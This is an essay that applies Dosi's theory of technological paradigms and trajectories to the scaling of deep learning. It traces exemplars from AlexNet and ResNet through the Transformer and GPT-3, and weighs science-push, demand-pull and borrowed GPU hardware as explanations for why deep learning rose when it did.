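# Technological Paradigms and Trajectories: Does the Scaling of Deep Learning Fit the Theory?

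## What a technological paradigm is, and what it means to scale a neural network

In the economics of innovation, a technological paradigm is what engineers in a field share: a body of knowledge, model solutions, rules of thumb about where to look for improvements, and standards for judging whether something is an improvement. A technological trajectory is the path along which a technology improves while its engineers keep to one paradigm. The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi established both terms in economics. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), he set out to explain what gives technical change its direction, and took the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop.

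Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. For more than a decade, its developers have made much of their progress by using larger networks, more data and more computing power. This pattern resembles a trajectory in Dosi's sense. Whether it is one depends on what "paradigm" and "trajectory" mean in his theory, where they are much narrower than everyday talk of "paradigm shifts" suggests.

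### Kuhn's exemplars and normal science

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argues that most scientists spend their careers extending an accepted theory to more cases and making its predictions more accurate. Kuhn called this work normal science and compared it to solving puzzles, because the field already agrees on which problems are worth solving and roughly what an answer should look like. When enough anomalies, or results that don't fit the theory, accumulate, the field enters a crisis and may then adopt a different paradigm. Kuhn called this change a scientific revolution.

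Critics complained that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for too many things. Peine (2006) recounts in *Technological Paradigms Revisited* that Kuhn responded by settling on two meanings in a postscript to the second edition of his book. The first is everything a scientific community is committed to, including its theories, rules and values. The second is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that the community accepts as a model for solving others. Kuhn thought the exemplar was the new idea in the book. People can copy and extend a good example even when they can't state the rules they are following, which is why Kuhn held that paradigms could be "more binding, and more complete than any set of rules".

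The point applies easily to engineering, where much of the skill lies in knowing how an existing machine works and how one might change it next. But Peine complains that most scholars who borrowed from Kuhn adopted his idea of dramatic revolutions and neglected his exemplars.

### From natural trajectories to Dosi's synthesis

Before Dosi, the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter saw a pattern in the direction of technical change. In a 1977 article they wrote of "natural trajectories", and their main example was the long drift towards mechanization. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, grant that nothing about the drift is natural, strictly speaking, but say its generality was impressive. Industries mechanized in rich and poor countries, broadly regardless of the relative prices of labour and machines. Dosi and Nelson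 describe the trend as inanimate energy replacing human and animal effort and, more recently, inanimate information processing replacing human cognition and control.

Scholars of technology had also used the word "paradigm" before Dosi. Peine credits Ron Johnston with coining "technological paradigm" in 1972, and finds the term again in a 1981 study of generic technologies by Granberg and Stankiewicz. Dosi's contribution was to use the paradigm to explain why there is a trajectory, and to bring economics into the explanation. Economists at the time tended to explain innovation by either the push of scientific discovery or the pull of market demand, and Dosi thought each explanation was incomplete.

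Dosi (1982) defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected scientific principles and selected materials. This selection leaves most of what is physically possible out of consideration. A paradigm can be divided into four components. Microelectronics, which Dosi studied closely, illustrates all four.

The first element is the knowledge base, the science and know-how that people in the field bring to a problem. For chips, this includes semiconductor physics and a great deal of practical manufacturing skill that no textbook fully records. Dosi and Nelson stress how much of any technology stays tacit in this way. Engineers can rule out many bad designs by analysis or simulation, but they still have to build a design to find out whether it works.

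A paradigm also has an exemplar, a model artifact that later designs refine. The integrated circuit is the exemplar in microelectronics, and the single-chip microprocessor, which Intel announced in 1971, is the exemplar in computing. Products within a paradigm can still differ widely. Dosi and Nelson note that two drugs for the same disease may have molecules with less in common than a 1937 Volkswagen Beetle and a modern Ferrari. Drug researchers still share a paradigm because they share a knowledge base and a way of searching.

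The search heuristic is the rule of thumb engineers use to decide which improvements to try and which to ignore. Chip engineers looked for ways to make circuits smaller, equipment that could print them at the smaller size, and better logic to put on the chip. The heuristic is useful largely because it rules options out. Dosi wrote that paradigms leave engineers and their organizations blind, so to speak, to other technological possibilities.

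The last element of a paradigm is its criteria of progress, the shared sense of what makes one design better than another. These criteria differ between technologies. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), the economist Carlota Perez notes that everyone expected microprocessors to become smaller as they improved, while in the 1950s and 1960s everyone expected cars and airplanes to become bigger.

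### A path through trade-offs

A trajectory can be defined more exactly using a space with one axis for each characteristic that matters in a technology. For an aircraft, the axes might be engine power, take-off weight, cruising speed, wing loading and range. Each model of aircraft is a point in this space, and its position reflects a compromise, since more range usually means more fuel and so more weight. A trajectory is the movement of these points over time in a fairly constant direction, as engineers find ways to improve the compromise itself. Dosi and Nelson report that aircraft have followed two trajectories, one civilian and one military, and that each is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

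For chips, the axes are the density of components, the speed of computation and the cost per bit of information. The best-known regularity is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two or three years. If a chip today has D transistors and the number doubles every T years, a chip made t years from now will have D × 2^(t/T). Ten doublings take twenty to thirty years at Moore's pace and multiply the count by 1,024.

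Dosi and Nelson observe that researchers keep finding narrow clusters of designs that move in steady directions. If engineers could change a technology in any direction at similar cost, designs should vary widely, because buyers want different things and prices differ from country to country. The variety should also grow as people recombine old techniques into new ones. Dosi and Nelson infer that designs stay within narrow clusters because the underlying knowledge is cumulative and specific, which makes some steps much easier than others.

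This inference can be tested. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, argue that a paradigm shapes the rate and direction of technical change, to a first approximation, regardless of market conditions. If so, the same regularities should appear under very different prices and break mainly when the knowledge base changes. A trajectory that changed direction after a jump in energy prices, while engineers' knowledge stayed the same, would be evidence against the theory.

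The evidence is decent but uneven. Dosi and Nelson remark that orderly patterns have appeared almost whenever people plotted a technology's main characteristics over time. But people tend to plot technologies that kept improving, so the sample may make the theory look better supported than it is. Dosi and Nelson also acknowledge that researchers have studied trajectories in production processes and their inputs far less than trajectories in products.

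A trajectory also leaves room for variety. Producers keep trying different compromises within the paradigm, and buyers keep choosing among them. Some progress along the trajectory comes from imbalances that earlier progress created. When one component improves, another may start to limit performance, and engineers then work on that one.

### When an advance changes the paradigm

Dosi and Nelson count an advance along an existing trajectory as normal progress, however large or fast it is. They keep the word "radical" for innovations that go with a change of paradigm. A thousandfold increase in the transistors on a chip is therefore normal progress if engineers achieved it by continuing to shrink the same kind of device. A new device may be radical even if it performs worse than the old one at first.

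Their example is the replacement of the vacuum valve (vacuum tube in American usage) by solid-state components such as the transistor. A valve controls a current by passing it through a vacuum from a heated electrode. Valve engineers worried about heat loss, vacuum quality, size, and lifespan. Solid-state components do the same job inside a piece of semiconductor. They need no vacuum, and because they have no heated electrode, heat loss mattered much less. Miniaturization, previously one concern among several, became far more important and set the direction of the industry for decades.

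Engineers drew on a different body of knowledge, and they also changed the dimensions along which they measured progress, or the weight they gave to each. Dosi and Nelson say only that a change of paradigm generally brings a change of trajectory. This claim risks circularity, because if the only sign of a new paradigm is a bend in the curve, "paradigm change" is just another name for the bend and doesn't explain it. The valve case avoids this problem because what the engineers had to learn is evidence of a change in knowledge, independent of the curve. Other cases will be harder to judge, because no one has specified how different two bodies of knowledge must be to count as separate.

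### Perez's wider concept

Perez uses the similar term *techno-economic* paradigm for something much larger, a model of best practice for a whole economy. It covers which inputs to rely on, how to organize a firm and where to look for profit. It develops around a technological revolution, by which Perez means a cluster of connected technologies that also changes how other industries work. Perez first called the paradigm a "technological style" and renamed it in 1984 to make the link with Dosi.

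At the centre of each revolution is an input that is cheap and getting cheaper, that looks inexhaustible, and that has uses nearly everywhere. Perez counts five revolutions since the eighteenth century:

| Start | Opening event | Cheap input |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, England | Water power |
| 1829 | Trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive | Coal |
| 1875 | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant in Pittsburgh | Steel |
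| 1908 | First Model T Ford | Oil |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | Microchips |

Dosi's concept of a paradigm covers much less than any row of this table. Dosi and Nelson give the semiconductor and the internal combustion engine as examples of paradigms in their sense, and describe Perez's version as a constellation of such paradigms. A technology can therefore open a new trajectory without starting a new revolution. On Perez's account, personal computers and the Internet both did this within the revolution that began in 1971. Someone who calls AI "a new paradigm" could mean it in Dosi's sense or Perez's, and evidence for the first does little to establish the second. From here on, "paradigm" without a qualifier means Dosi's.

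### How well the borrowing from Kuhn holds up

Engineering differs from science in ways that weaken the comparison. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of the 1982 article, Dosi conceded that the similarities between science and technology might be tenuous. García Farjat makes the philosophical case against the analogy in *Sobre los paradigmas tecnológicos de G. Dosi*, which compares the two theories point by point.

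One complaint is that different technologies for the same purpose commonly coexist for a long time, whereas Kuhn's rival paradigms coexist only during the short period of a revolution, after which one prevails. Valves, for instance, remained in guitar amplifiers and high-power transmitters long after transistors had replaced them elsewhere. The complaint is true, but it is a limited problem, because the test that Dosi and Nelson propose does not require the old paradigm to vanish. According to the STEPS Centre's summary, Dosi also says that paradigms need not conquer everything.

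García Farjat also objects that the people who choose a technological paradigm are not like those who choose a scientific one. Kuhn's scientists choose by the standards of their own community, whereas firms, customers and public agencies all have a say in which technology prevails, and profit is one of their standards. The analogy is loose on this point. One could reply that Dosi departed from Kuhn on purpose, since an economic theory of technology that left out markets would not be much use.

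The most important gap in the theory concerns crisis. Kuhn explained the fall of paradigms by the build-up of anomalies, but García Farjat finds little in Dosi's work to match this. Dosi's work suggests in general terms that opportunities within a paradigm eventually run out, but doesn't explain what the warning signs are or why one successor wins rather than another. The theory is therefore better for describing past changes of paradigm than for predicting when the next will happen. Dosi offered no mathematical model for predicting which paradigm would emerge, and did not think that economic and institutional forces fixed the outcome in advance.

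The concept's defenders mostly argue that it is useful. In *Technological paradigms*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, von Tunzelmann, Malerba and colleagues (2008) argue that the idea helps to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both the science-push and the demand-pull models of innovation. They draw the policy lesson that governing innovation takes a suitable mixture of markets and governments rather than a choice between them. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it leaves the likeness to Kuhn about as loose as before. García Farjat also quotes the management scholar David Teece, who thought the approach described most innovation well but warned firms against treating it as advice, because a firm sometimes has to work outside its paradigm. It seems reasonable to keep Kuhn's exemplars and normal progress, which have clear counterparts in engineering, and to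 rely much less on the parallel with scientific revolutions.

### Neural networks and how developers scale them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Its input is a set of numbers representing an image, a sound or a piece of text, which passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the output on. The parameters are these weights and a few similar constants. "Deep" learning is named for the number of layers.

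Programmers start the parameters at more or less random values, and an algorithm then adjusts them. The network makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would make the error larger or smaller. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats these steps a great many times.

A language model predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures the network's error. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69; if it was one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers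 average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen in training. A lower average, also called log-perplexity, is better. An average loss of 1.39 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb for language models puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Roughly two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Double both the parameters and the tokens, and the bill goes up fourfold. (Some recent designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those N should count only the parameters in use.)

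Scaling a neural network means increasing its parameters, its training data and the compute they require, usually together. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Developers have been willing to pay for such increases partly because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the loss to model size, data and compute. Scaling is a choice of direction, because the developer spends a large share of the budget on size and could instead have spent it on a different learning method or on hand-written rules.

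Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text or other data. This gives the model wide knowledge but does not specifically train it to be helpful. Later stages adapt the model, and reinforcement learning is one of the main methods. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers rely largely on this method to train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering.

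Inference is the use of a finished model. The parameters normally stay fixed, and the network produces its answer one token at a time, using roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Inference scaling means deliberately using more computation at this stage, by letting the model reason at greater length or by having it make several attempts and keeping the best. It can improve a model's answers without adding parameters.

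## The models that later researchers copied, from AlexNet to GPT-3

An exemplar shows that a problem can be solved, gives others a method to follow, and has shortcomings that become the next problems to work on. The two clearest cases in deep learning are the image classifier AlexNet and the language model GPT-3.

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, apply Kuhn's idea to the field. They argue that researchers commit to a type of model, such as neural networks or decision trees, after it has a great success that they take as a sign of wider promise. The commitment influences which problems they choose and which solutions they consider. When a neural network does badly, a committed researcher adjusts the layers or blames a shortage of data, and is slow to try another type of model.

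The innovation scholar Devendra Sahal wrote about a related idea, the technological guidepost, in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985). TheoryHub's entry defines it as the basic design of an innovation that charts the course of later innovation. A standard example is the Douglas DC-3, an all-metal 1930s airliner whose general layout later propeller airliners kept as they grew larger and faster. A guidepost is a design, whereas an exemplar also includes the way of working that produced the design, and this difference matters for GPT-3.

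### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest using part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Everyone trained on the same images and faced the same hidden test, so the results were easy to compare.

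The early winners used formulas designed by engineers to pick out edges and textures, then fed those measurements to a fairly simple statistical classifier that sorted the images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that learned the whole task from raw pixels.

AlexNet has about 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, so a filter that learns to detect an edge can detect it anywhere. The last three are fully connected and combine the filters' outputs into a label. The units use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple non-linear operation that turns negative numbers into zero and makes training faster. To stop the network from memorizing its training images, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored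 copies of them and used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so they split it across two Nvidia gaming cards and trained it for five to six days.

AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 15.3% entry had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The organizers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), reports an error of 16.4% when the team used only the contest's data, which is still a lead of almost ten points. The runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year, though some categories had changed.

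Other researchers quickly switched to deep networks. AlexNet was the only one in the 2012 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 and almost all in 2014 were deep convolutional networks, and several teams listed the AlexNet paper as a key reference.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
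| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Eight-layer convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Average of several convolutional networks |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 22 layers |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Up to 152 layers, with shortcuts |

AlexNet's successors kept its convolutional layers, ReLU, use of graphics cards and practice of learning everything from labelled pixels, but they kept much less of the rest. GoogLeNet replaced AlexNet's large fully connected layers with averaging, as *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) describes, and ResNet did not use dropout.

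ResNet also shows how an exemplar passes on its problems. If eight layers worked well, more layers should work better, and for a while they did. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that an ordinary 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9% when only the first guess counted. It did worse even on its own training images, so memorization wasn't the cause. This was odd, since the extra layers could in principle have passed their input along unchanged. The team's remedy was a shortcut that carries the input x of a small group of layers around them and adds it to their output:

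y = F(x) + x

The layers then have to learn only a correction, F(x). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed. Researchers needed this fix only because they had already decided to improve networks by making them deeper.

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the ImageNet task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The winning entry's error rate had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, and the organizers then retired the classification contest.

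### The Transformer and GPT-2

AlexNet's approach needed labeled data and produced a model that could do only one task. Language researchers at first worked in much the same way, mostly with recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time. Each step needs the result of the one before, which makes poor use of a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the waiting. Their design, the Transformer, relies on an operation called attention. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query with all the keys to score how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form, with Q, K and V holding the queries, keys and values, this is

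Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The network can do this for all the tokens of a training text at the same time.

The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. It was still a specialized system, trained on millions of paired sentences. Vaswani and colleagues built it partly from the image researchers' components, including ResNet's shortcuts, ReLU and dropout.

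OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained on web pages instead of paired sentences. It is a Transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, credits it with showing that one language model could potentially do several tasks without further training. It often performed poorly, scoring just 4% on Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries. But larger versions did better than smaller ones, which led OpenAI to try a far larger model, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023).

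### GPT-3 and its copies

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's architecture almost unchanged but made the model over a hundred times larger. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web. The team also trained seven smaller versions, which let them isolate the effect of size.

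The usual way to adapt a language model was fine-tuning, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. With GPT-3, a user could instead put examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new word to translate. The model continued the pattern, and its parameters stayed fixed. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples.

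On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly without examples in the prompt and 71.2% with them. The best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory scored 60.5%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, below a fine-tuned model's 36.6%. It was also weak at comparing two sentences. A bug in a filter had let some test material into its training data, and retraining would have cost too much, but the team judged that this affected few of the results. GPT-3's main achievement was coming close to the best results on so many tasks without being specifically trained for them.

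The paper also listed problems to work on next. Brown and colleagues expected scaling up pure text prediction to eventually "hit limits", and suggested learning goals from human feedback, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. Because the model was expensive to run, they also suggested distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Developers later did all of these.

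Meta made the closest copy of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) state in *OPT* that their models and training settings "largely follow" GPT-3's, and their largest model has the same width and the same number of layers and attention units. It roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tests. Training the model was harder than copying the design. The run took at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 faulty machines out of the cluster in two months. When the loss shot up, they went back to a saved version and reduced the size of the training steps. Their published logbook illustrates how much of a technology stays tacit until someone writes it down.

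Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3 for outside researchers to study, so its model's likeness to GPT-3 is weak evidence of the field's general direction. Models from organizations with their own plans are better evidence. DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM and BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, were all large Transformers that predicted the next token and could be given tasks through a prompt.

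Developers could also have chosen bidirectional models, which read the text on both sides of a gap. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that much of the recent literature favoured these models, and thought that one of GPT-3's size would probably be better for fine-tuning. Most developers of large general models followed the GPT design anyway. By Sahal's definition, the guidepost here is the Transformer or GPT-2, since GPT-3 added so little to the design. Developers instead took from GPT-3 the practice of training one very large general model and describing the task in the prompt.

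### One paradigm or two?

Researchers learned from AlexNet to train deep networks on graphics processors with labelled data, and from GPT-3 to train one general model on unlabelled text and enlarge it. These could reasonably be called two paradigms, because the source of data changed and the standard of success shifted from the error rate on one task to competence across dozens. Laboratories that were good at collecting labels lost much of their advantage.

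The knowledge base changed much less. GPT-3's developers still trained a deep network in the same basic way as AlexNet's, and relied on shortcut connections that image researchers had invented. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both the AlexNet and GPT-3 papers. By contrast, knowing how to maintain a good vacuum became nearly worthless when transistors replaced valves.

Scaling was also part of the approach from the beginning. Dotan and Milli quote the AlexNet paper as suggesting that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) calls scaling the dominant search heuristic of current AI and places the fundamental break earlier, in the shift from symbolic AI, which used explicit rules, to statistical learning. Moggi writes from within Dosi's school and thanks Dosi for reviewing the paper, so this application of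 the theory is informed but not independent.

Moggi's boundary is also rather wide. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier era of large language models that began in 2005, when Google showed that its translation system kept improving with more training text. These were n-gram models, which estimate the next word from counts of short word sequences. By 2007 one of them had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, more than GPT-3, though neural translation later displaced them. They were statistical, they learned from unlabelled text, and their builders were enthusiastic about scaling them. But a table of word counts has little in common with a deep network, so a shared enthusiasm for scale is not enough to place two technologies in the same paradigm.

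On balance, AlexNet and GPT-3 look like successive exemplars within one paradigm, because most of what engineers had to know carried over. But GPT-3 changed the criteria for progress, so someone who gives those criteria more weight than the knowledge base could fairly count two paradigms.

### Achievements that people admired but copied less

If an exemplar is just whatever people copied, the concept is circular and can't explain the copying. To avoid this, we need cases where an impressive success did not become a general recipe, and an explanation of why others did.

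AlphaGo is the best-known candidate. In 2016 this DeepMind system beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined neural networks, which suggested moves and judged positions, with a search through possible continuations, and it improved by playing against itself. DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, and hobbyists built strong programs using similar methods. But the method relied on exact rules and a clear winner, which most problems in language or vision lacked, while GPT-3's training method needed only text. AlphaGo was an exemplar for games and a few similar problems but much less so for AI in general, although reasoning models have since made reinforcement learning central again.

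AlexNet's predecessors are a harder test because their technology was so similar. Dotan and Milli note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but with far less effect than AlexNet. They attribute much of the difference to ImageNet itself. The rival PASCAL contest had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010, so success on ImageNet looked much more like success at vision as a whole. They add that AlexNet's win changed how researchers judged models, because they came to compare them under the conditions that suit deep learning best, with plentiful data and computing power.

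So to be copied, a good recipe also had to succeed on a problem that people saw as representative of many others, and to work without rare conditions such as a perfect simulator. This account is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, and it would be hard to predict the next exemplar with it.

### What remains of the recipe in 2026

The leading companies disclose little about how they build their models. Most published designs are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These designs suggest that the broad recipe has changed less than its details.

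| Ingredient | Exemplar | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks trained on parallel chips | AlexNet | Universal, on far larger clusters |
| Hand-labelled data as the main source | AlexNet | Common in specialist systems; a small share of what general models learn from |
| Dropout | AlexNet | Rare in the pretraining of large language models |
| Shortcuts around layers | ResNet | Standard |
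| Attention | Transformer | Standard, often in cheaper variants |
| Next-token pretraining on broad text | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Still the first stage, with much more training after it |
| Tasks given in the prompt | GPT-3 | Standard, usually as plain instructions and often without examples |
| Every parameter active for every token | GPT-3 | Many large models activate only a fraction |

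## Why deep learning won: science, demand and borrowed hardware

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, 23 years after researchers first trained a convolutional network in essentially the same way. A theory of innovation should explain the delay. The obvious candidates are science-push and demand-pull, both of which Dosi found incomplete.

### Science-push and demand-pull

In the science-push account, researchers discover something, engineers turn it into products, and customers buy them. This fits some cases, but Dosi and Nelson point out that technology often advances before science does. Engineers built working steam engines before physicists had a theory of them, and airplanes flew a few decades before applied science showed that flight was possible. Dosi and Nelson also cite studies suggesting that the science that industrial laboratories apply is usually not very new.

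The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand-pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reduces the case to two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to the chance of profit. The second is that larger markets attract more invention, partly because inventions for them earn more and partly because more people run into the problems that need solving. For example, as Americans bought more cars and tractors in the early twentieth century, patents for both rose and patents for horseshoes fell.

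Schmookler's main evidence was a count of patents on capital goods, the equipment that firms use in production. He sorted the patents by the industry that would use them and compared the counts with how much each industry invested. Across as many as 23 industries between 1936 and 1950, investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents. When he sorted patents by the industry that produced them, sales accounted for only about 43% of the variation. Schmookler attributed the difference to knowledge, which lets chemical and electronics firms invent more per dollar of sales than sugar refiners can. Demand still determines which industries' problems those firms work on.

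Scherer repeated the test with 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received in 1976 and 1977. Four students read each patent to work out which industries would use the invention. Investment accounted for 54% of the variation in capital-goods patents across 245 industries. The using industry's purchases accounted for only 15% of the variation in patents for new materials. Demand clearly matters, but Schmookler had chosen to study capital-goods inventions, the type that suited his theory best.

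Other researchers went further and concluded from studies of individual firms that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and found many of the conclusions invalid. Economists use "demand" to mean how much people will buy at a given price, but the studies used it for almost any perceived need. Every successful product meets some need, so this kind of explanation can hardly fail. The studies also tended to leave out basic research and to confuse an invention's commercial success with its origin. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand is necessary but not sufficient, and that science and demand are both crucial.

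Later research didn't settle the matter, and Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, judged the empirical studies inconclusive as a whole. But Dosi and Nelson report that the economist Christopher Freeman found most "demand led" innovations to be fairly minor steps along established trajectories. The early history of synthetic materials, drugs and dyes showed the opposite of Schmookler's pattern. Demand may therefore explain progress within a paradigm better than it explains the arrival of a new one.

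### Dosi's answer

In Dosi's theory, science opens up a set of possible paradigms, and economic and institutional forces select among them. These forces include the prospect of profit, the interests of existing firms and the needs of public agencies. For instance, the requirements of the American military and space programmes strongly influenced the early trajectory of semiconductors.

Dosi and Nelson distinguish several ways in which markets can select technologies. Firms may look for different improvements, or move their research money from one technology to another. Prices can also change which inventions succeed, even if inventors work as they did before. A firm adopts a new technique only if it costs less overall than the old one. If the price of one input falls, a technique that was too expensive for twenty years can become worth adopting, even if nobody has improved it.

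These accounts predict different dates for the rise of deep learning. If science-push were enough, deep learning should have taken off soon after the key discoveries, allowing some years for development. If demand-pull were enough, it should have taken off once people wanted what it could do and could pay for it. On Dosi's account, it could take off long after both, when something changed how technologies were selected.

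| Development | Date |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963, with reinventions in the 1970s and 1980s |
| Language models in speech recognition | 1975 |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Google's translation system trained on over a trillion words | 2005 |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on graphics chips | 2006 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| AlexNet | 2012 |

### Old science and old demand

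Backpropagation calculates corrections to a deep network's parameters by working backwards from the error in its output. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the method's invention to 1963 and its combination with convolutional networks to 1989. In Hooker's view, researchers then had most of the algorithms they needed, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s.

But some of the delay was scientific. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes several mistaken beliefs that held the field back. Researchers thought that training a network with many layers would be unstable or get stuck at a poor solution. They also misapplied statistical theory and concluded that a very large network was bound to memorize its examples. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky campaigned against neural networks, and he and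 Seymour Papert proved that shallow ones could not do certain complex tasks, which put many people off the whole approach.

Newer techniques such as dropout also helped. But *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a journalist's history published by Understanding AI, finds few design differences between AlexNet and the networks that Yann LeCun built at Bell Labs in the 1990s. AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's 1998 network, which had 60,000, but only eight layers to its seven.

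LeCun's work is also a problem for a simple demand-pull account. Banks were willing to pay for machines that could read cheques, and at one point in the 1990s his system read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did poorly on larger and more complicated images, and many researchers moved on to other methods.

Translation provides a better test, because by 2005 Google had nearly everything that demand-pull requires. It had a product that people wanted, plenty of money, more than a thousand processor cores and a huge amount of text. It still chose to translate using tables of word counts. The idea of using a neural network was available. Saphra and colleagues note that researchers put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but that the approach began to gain traction only about eight years later. Google Translate switched to neural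 networks in 2016.

Demand grew in those years as more people went online and smartphones gave them new reasons to talk to a computer or search their photographs. That probably made companies more interested in any method that worked. But steady growth in demand can't easily explain why deep learning stayed marginal for two decades and then displaced its rivals within a few years.

### The chips that gamers paid for

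Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. If W is a table of weights and X a table of inputs, each entry in the output table Y is

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ Xₖⱼ

No entry in Y depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could calculate them all at once. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables gives a million entries, each of which takes a thousand multiplications.

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is poorly suited to large matrix multiplications. It is built to follow complicated instructions in order, and it exchanges data with memory through a narrow channel. The multiplications quickly fill that channel, so the processor has to wait for numbers to arrive. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simple execution units working side by side. Games need these units to draw different parts of the screen at the same time.

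By the early 1980s, neural network researchers had said in print that they needed parallel machines. Engineers built several over the next two decades, but some were better suited to the logic programs then popular in AI than to neural networks, and the chips designed for neural networks never found enough buyers. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which is hard to justify for a few laboratories. Gamers covered that cost for GPUs by buying millions of them.

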